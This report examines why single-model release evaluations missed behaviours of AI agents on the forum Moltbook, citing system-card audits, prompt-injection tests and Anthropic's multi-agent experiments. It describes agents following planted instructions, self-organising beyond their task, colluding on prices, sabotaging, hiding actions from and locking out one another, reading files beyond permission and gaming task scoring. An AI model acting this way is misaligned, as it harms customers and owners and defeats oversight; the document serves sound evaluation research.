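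## Why did tests of single models before release not cover these settings?

The release evaluations in system cards mostly test one model in a setting its developer built. On Moltbook, the same model may run in software the developer didn't write, with weeks of accumulated notes, among agents that run on other companies' models. Some developers have recently begun to include parts of this in their tests.

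### What a release evaluation covers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is a good example of current practice. Published on 1 September, it covers seven areas: catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, the safety of agents, alignment, model welfare and general capabilities. The section on agents covers misuse by people and the agents' resistance to prompt injection.

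The broadest test of behaviour is an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions. In each session, a second model, the investigator, probes the new model in one of about 2,100 scenarios. The investigator can write the new model's instructions, play its user, give it tools on an isolated computer, and rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the new model on several dozen measures, such as deceiving users or taking actions that need a person's approval.

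Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots in this audit, and several apply to Moltbook. The audit has limited coverage of very long runs. The investigator plays any other agents a scenario calls for, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may not reproduce how real groups of agents behave. Flaws in the simulated computers can also reveal to the model that it is in a test.

Release evaluations include tests labelled "Multi-Agent". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists them in the chapter on capabilities, along with mathematics and coding. They measure how well agents work as a team on a shared task, not how an agent treats unfamiliar agents that have other owners.

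OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) goes further, largely because of an incident during the company's testing. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very hard cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found one another on a message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and formed a hierarchy, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

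In one of the tests that OpenAI developed afterwards, an agent has a browsing task but no internet access. It can reach a simulated message board, which OpenAI had filled with messages encouraging the agent to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% doesn't show how often Sol would do the same in ordinary use. But OpenAI published these results after it had released Sol, when people were already running agents on the model.

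OpenAI also notes that none of the new tests measures how often agents working for the same user contact one another, a behavior its staff had noticed internally.

### Personas and software that owners change

Anthropic's investigator can give a model almost any instructions, so release evaluations cover unusual personas. But owners write their persona files after release, and the developer has no list of them. Some files also change while the agent is running, as may have happened with the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh.

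Wilson and colleagues' May 2026 experiment with 13 OpenClaw agents gives some idea of how much these settings matter. They woke each agent about every 20 minutes, for a total of about 400 sessions over the week. One agent had the default settings. The other 12 were in three groups of four, and within each group the researchers varied the persona file, the model, or the operating rules and memory. Every agent followed the same seven-step checklist for visiting the site.

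| What varied | Words per post or comment | Question marks per 100 sentences | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Forums used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona file | 9.3 to 261.5 | 0 to 23.4 | 3.2 to 32.7 | 4 to 9 |
| Model | 95.6 to 215.9 | 0 to 2.6 | 13.6 to 20.2 | 1 to 6 |
| Operating rules and memory | 66.2 to 93.2 | 5.0 to 18.6 | 4.8 to 7.0 | 4 to 11 |
| Nothing (default agent) | 91.9 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |

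The most talkative persona wrote 28 times as many words per message as the least talkative one, Oracle, which had instructions to speak rarely. Without Oracle, the ratio is 3.1, not much larger than the ratio of 2.3 between the wordiest and tersest models. The operating rules made even less difference to message length. Personas still had the largest effect on how often agents disagreed.

The operating rules are the closest thing in the experiment to a guardrail. They let two agents post as they saw fit and required two others to check each action for accuracy, safety and validity first. One agent in each pair kept its notes, while the researchers wiped the other's files every session.

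| | Kept notes | Lost notes |
|---|---|---|
| Free to post | 8 forums | 5 forums |
| Had to check first | 4 forums | 11 forums |

Wilson and colleagues suggest that the agent in the bottom-right cell explored the most forums because it had no memory to form habits from. But among the agents that were free to post, the one without notes explored fewer forums, so this explanation fits only half the data. OpenClaw also kept each agent in one continuous session across wake-ups, so the agents without notes may still have been able to read some earlier exchanges. Each cell had only one agent, so chance could explain the whole pattern.

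All of these measures concern style, so the experiment can't show whether a guardrail makes an agent safer. It also can't show how personas drift, because the researchers stopped agents from editing their persona files.

OpenAI's tests provide better evidence that a scaffold's instructions affect safety. The company placed models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, then counted unintended outcomes such as data leaks and unauthorised purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol caused such an outcome in 18.8% of cases without OpenAI's policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, and in 8.0% with the policy in its instructions. For unauthorised transactions, the policy lowered the rate from 38.0% to 7.4%. OpenAI's users get this policy by default, but someone who builds an agent at home may write a weaker one or none.

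In the same results, GPT-6 Astra's overall rate was 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it, so the newer model depended much less on being told when to ask. If that holds for other models and other kinds of instruction, testing every owner's set-up will matter less. Depending less on instructions won't help when an owner deliberately asks for bad behaviour.

### Agents with weeks of memory

A release test usually starts a model with no history or with a short one that the tester wrote. An OpenClaw agent with a 30-minute heartbeat can wake 1,440 times in a month and may add to its notes each time. After a month, two agents that began with identical files could have very different notes, and the developer would not have tested the model with either set.

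Two cases give good reason to think that these notes matter. Simulated agents swapped behaviour when their histories were swapped, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the AI Village had notes full of supposed bugs.

OpenAI examined the problem in September, before it launched its always-on agents, called dots. In one test, a dot did an initial task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, all in the same environment. Its permissions often changed between tasks without anyone saying so. The share of runs with a moderate violation, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, rose from 8.6% with five tasks in between to 19.7% with ten. There were no severe violations.

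Some of this rise is to be expected, because a longer run has more opportunities to go wrong. If the chance of a violation were the same for every task, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would imply

1 − (1 − 0.086)^(12/7) = 14.3%

over 12. The observed 19.7% is higher, which could be chance or could mean that accumulated material makes violations more likely. When OpenAI gave the agents an explicit budget for reasoning, the results for the longer runs improved. Twelve tasks is also still far from a month of heartbeats, and it would be unwise to extrapolate from two points.

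OpenAI also gave agents simulated deadlines of up to a year, with a clock and a way to wait. Longer deadlines didn't make the agents more likely to work around warnings. This is reassuring about their patience, but it isn't much of a test of memory, because the agents didn't have a year of notes.

A better test would start from the files of real agents that had been running for weeks. Anthropic already starts some audit sessions from real internal work, but only sparingly, because it worries about fitting its tests too closely to one situation and because a history written by an older model may look unnatural to a new one. It also has no access to the notes that other people's agents keep on their owners' laptops. Owners could volunteer these notes, and AI Digest already shares the Village's records with researchers.

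### The other agents in the room

How often a model misbehaves depends on what it reads. Suppose that a model responds badly to 0.1% of ordinary posts and to 20% of posts of some unusual kind. If 1% of the posts in a test are of the unusual kind, the overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.3%

If the unusual kind then makes up 30% of a forum, the rate is

0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 20% = 6.1%

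The model hasn't changed, but its failure rate is 20 times as high. On an agent forum, other agents determine this mix, and it can change overnight, as it did when token commands flooded Moltbook in February. The other agents also read the model's posts, and the model reads their replies. Tests that use a fixed set of questions, or a message board the tester wrote in advance, leave this out.

Testing every possible group is also impractical. Suppose that owners choose among 20 models and ten scaffolds. That gives 200 pairings of model and scaffold, before anyone writes a persona file. The number of different groups of four is

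(200 × 199 × 198 × 197) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 64,684,950

| Agents in the group | Different groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 19,900 |
| 3 | 1,313,400 |
| 4 | 64,684,950 |

If Anthropic used each of its 4,100 audit sessions on a different group of four, it would cover about one group in 16,000.

These numbers make the problem look worse than it probably is. Many groups would behave in much the same way, and people don't choose software at random. Most agents on Moltbook use OpenClaw, so a tester could start with OpenClaw and the most popular models. Random samples are also quite good at finding common problems. If one group in 1,000 had a fault that always appeared when tested, a random sample of 4,100 groups would have a 98% chance of including at least one with the fault. But if only one group in 100,000 had it, the chance would be about 4%, even though roughly 650 groups would have the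 fault.

At least one developer has tried a model in a mixed room before releasing it. According to ampdot's appeal on Manifund, Act I received the model Hermes 3 405B a week before the public did. Ampdot wrote that this helped the community understand the model's abilities and behaviour. But without counts of what happened, the developer would have had trouble using the results to decide whether the model was ready.

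### How much can a clean result rule out?

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare behaviour. If a model fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that gives this a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

A model that never fails in 10,000 trials could still have a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 3,400 of the roughly 11.25 million comments in Ayan's two months of Moltbook data would be failures, though the true number could be zero. A tester would need about 34 million trials without a failure to bring the limit down to a single comment.

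Real tests are often much smaller. OpenAI gave dots misleading hints in 151 tasks and saw no misaligned behaviour, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 2%. OpenAI says that seeing no failures in such tests doesn't establish that a model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of test sessions to characterise, and calls this an inherent limitation. In one of thousands of trials in its external testing, for example, Fable 5.1 used a flaw in a partner's test environment to read files that it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its records and found that an earlier model, Fable 5, had done the same thing. Anthropic considers the incident minor.

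The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble what agents encounter after release. This resemblance matters more than the number of trials. In the earlier example, more trials with the wrong mix of posts would only have measured the lower rate more precisely.

### Anthropic's experiments with groups

The closest laboratory counterpart to these open spaces is a set of experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026. All the agents ran on Claude models, so the experiments don't cover mixed populations, but they show several problems that appear only with more than one agent.

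Agents with the same model and similar instructions tend to make the same decisions. In one case, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

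The consequences were worse when agents shared a limited resource. In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with a fixed capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, some sending 30 a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. A single agent that checks the queue too often is only a nuisance, and a test of one agent might well have recorded this behavior as persistence.

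If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of making a particular mistake and act independently, about ten will make it. If they instead all make the same decision, there is a 99% chance that none will make the mistake and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. The average is ten in both cases, so a test that measures only one agent's failure rate can't distinguish a few agents failing regularly from all of them occasionally failing at once.

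Anthropic expects agents in open spaces to vary more than this because they have different histories and run on different models. That seems right, although Moltbook's agents shared a scaffold, a checklist and often the default persona.

**Price collusion.** Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game. Each agent was a seller trying to maximise its own profit, and all paid the same wholesale price of 10. In the standard version of this game, buyers choose the cheapest seller. If three sellers charge 15 and share 30 buyers, each earns 10 × 5 = 50. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 gets all 30 buyers and earns about 150. The others then have to respond, which should push the price down toward 10.

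When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once, and by the third round they explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Nobody had told them to cooperate. An agent that maximises profit for its owner may be doing what the owner asked, and the harm falls on customers who aren't part of the conversation.

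In the experiment on incompatible goals, three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language. Each copy started with no information about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, hid their actions and sometimes locked one another out. Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent winning by force or with no settlement. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, in some cases after one agent had forced the others out and then reversed this.

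The agents had ordinary instructions, and any one of them could have finished the job harmlessly by itself, so a test with a single agent would have found nothing wrong. The improvement in Mythos 5 suggests that some of these failures will become rarer as models improve, but Anthropic warns that more capable models can also use force more quickly. Owners don't always want a truce, either. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest between the three languages, and the losers gave up their assigned task.

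**Group decisions.** Anthropic also gave four agents different sets of facts about a choice between two options. The facts all four shared pointed to the wrong option, and the facts that showed the right one were spread among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, less often than chance. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The models could evidently understand the evidence, but the agents either didn't mention what only they knew or didn't argue for it once the group had agreed.

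In a related test, one of an agent's four sources sometimes lied. As it lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The problems found in the two tests need opposite corrections, because an agent that trusts others less will be harder to deceive but will also ignore a colleague who is right.

### What the tests did foresee

Much of what agents posted on Moltbook came from their training text and their owners' instructions, and a tester could have seen it by giving one model the same persona, checklist and posts to read. Brach and colleagues cite a finding by Zhang and colleagues that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which they take as a sign that people often triggered the posts. The same pattern could also appear if owners switched off their computers at night, but in both cases people determined the timing.

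Some release tests also gave useful warnings. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.5 for prompt injection in coding, computer use and web browsing before Moltbook opened. In February 2026, Anthropic reported tests of Claude Opus 4.6 for sabotage and for exploiting flaws in the scoring of its tasks. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (ypyl, 2026) reports that the same model had also colluded on prices and made false claims while trying to win. These findings came six months before Anthropic's own pricing experiments.

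The table sorts the main behaviours by how much warning there was. "Foreseen" means developers had already seen the behaviour in tests or were testing for it. "Foreseeable" means earlier evidence pointed to it, even if no release test covered it.

| Behaviour | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about consciousness | Foreseen | Claude wrote about it in Anthropic's tests in 2025 |
| Malicious instructions in posts | Foreseen | Developers already tested for prompt injection |
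| Reply loops | Foreseeable | They follow from bots that answer every message |
| Refusals and habits spreading between models | Foreseeable | Models tend to continue the text in front of them |
| One agent's invention becoming a shared belief | Foreseeable | Models often invent facts, and agents copy claims into their notes |
| Floods of token commands and spam | Foreseeable | Owners could profit, and spammers had long used social bots |
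| A lobster religion | Foreseeable | Two copies of Claude had invented a joke religion in 2024 |
| Shallow threads and few returned comments | Neither | Agents in the best-known earlier simulation had formed relationships |
| A published attack on a volunteer who rejected code | Neither | The persona made arguments likely, but not an attack on a named person |
| About 1,200 separate agents organising themselves | Neither | OpenAI developed tests for this only after it happened |

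Some of these verdicts are debatable, and hindsight makes almost anything look foreseeable. For example, someone who noticed on the first day that Moltbook's checklist had no step for checking replies could have predicted the shallow threads. Developers could test foresight more fairly by writing down, before the next such network opens, which behaviours they expect from their models there and how often.
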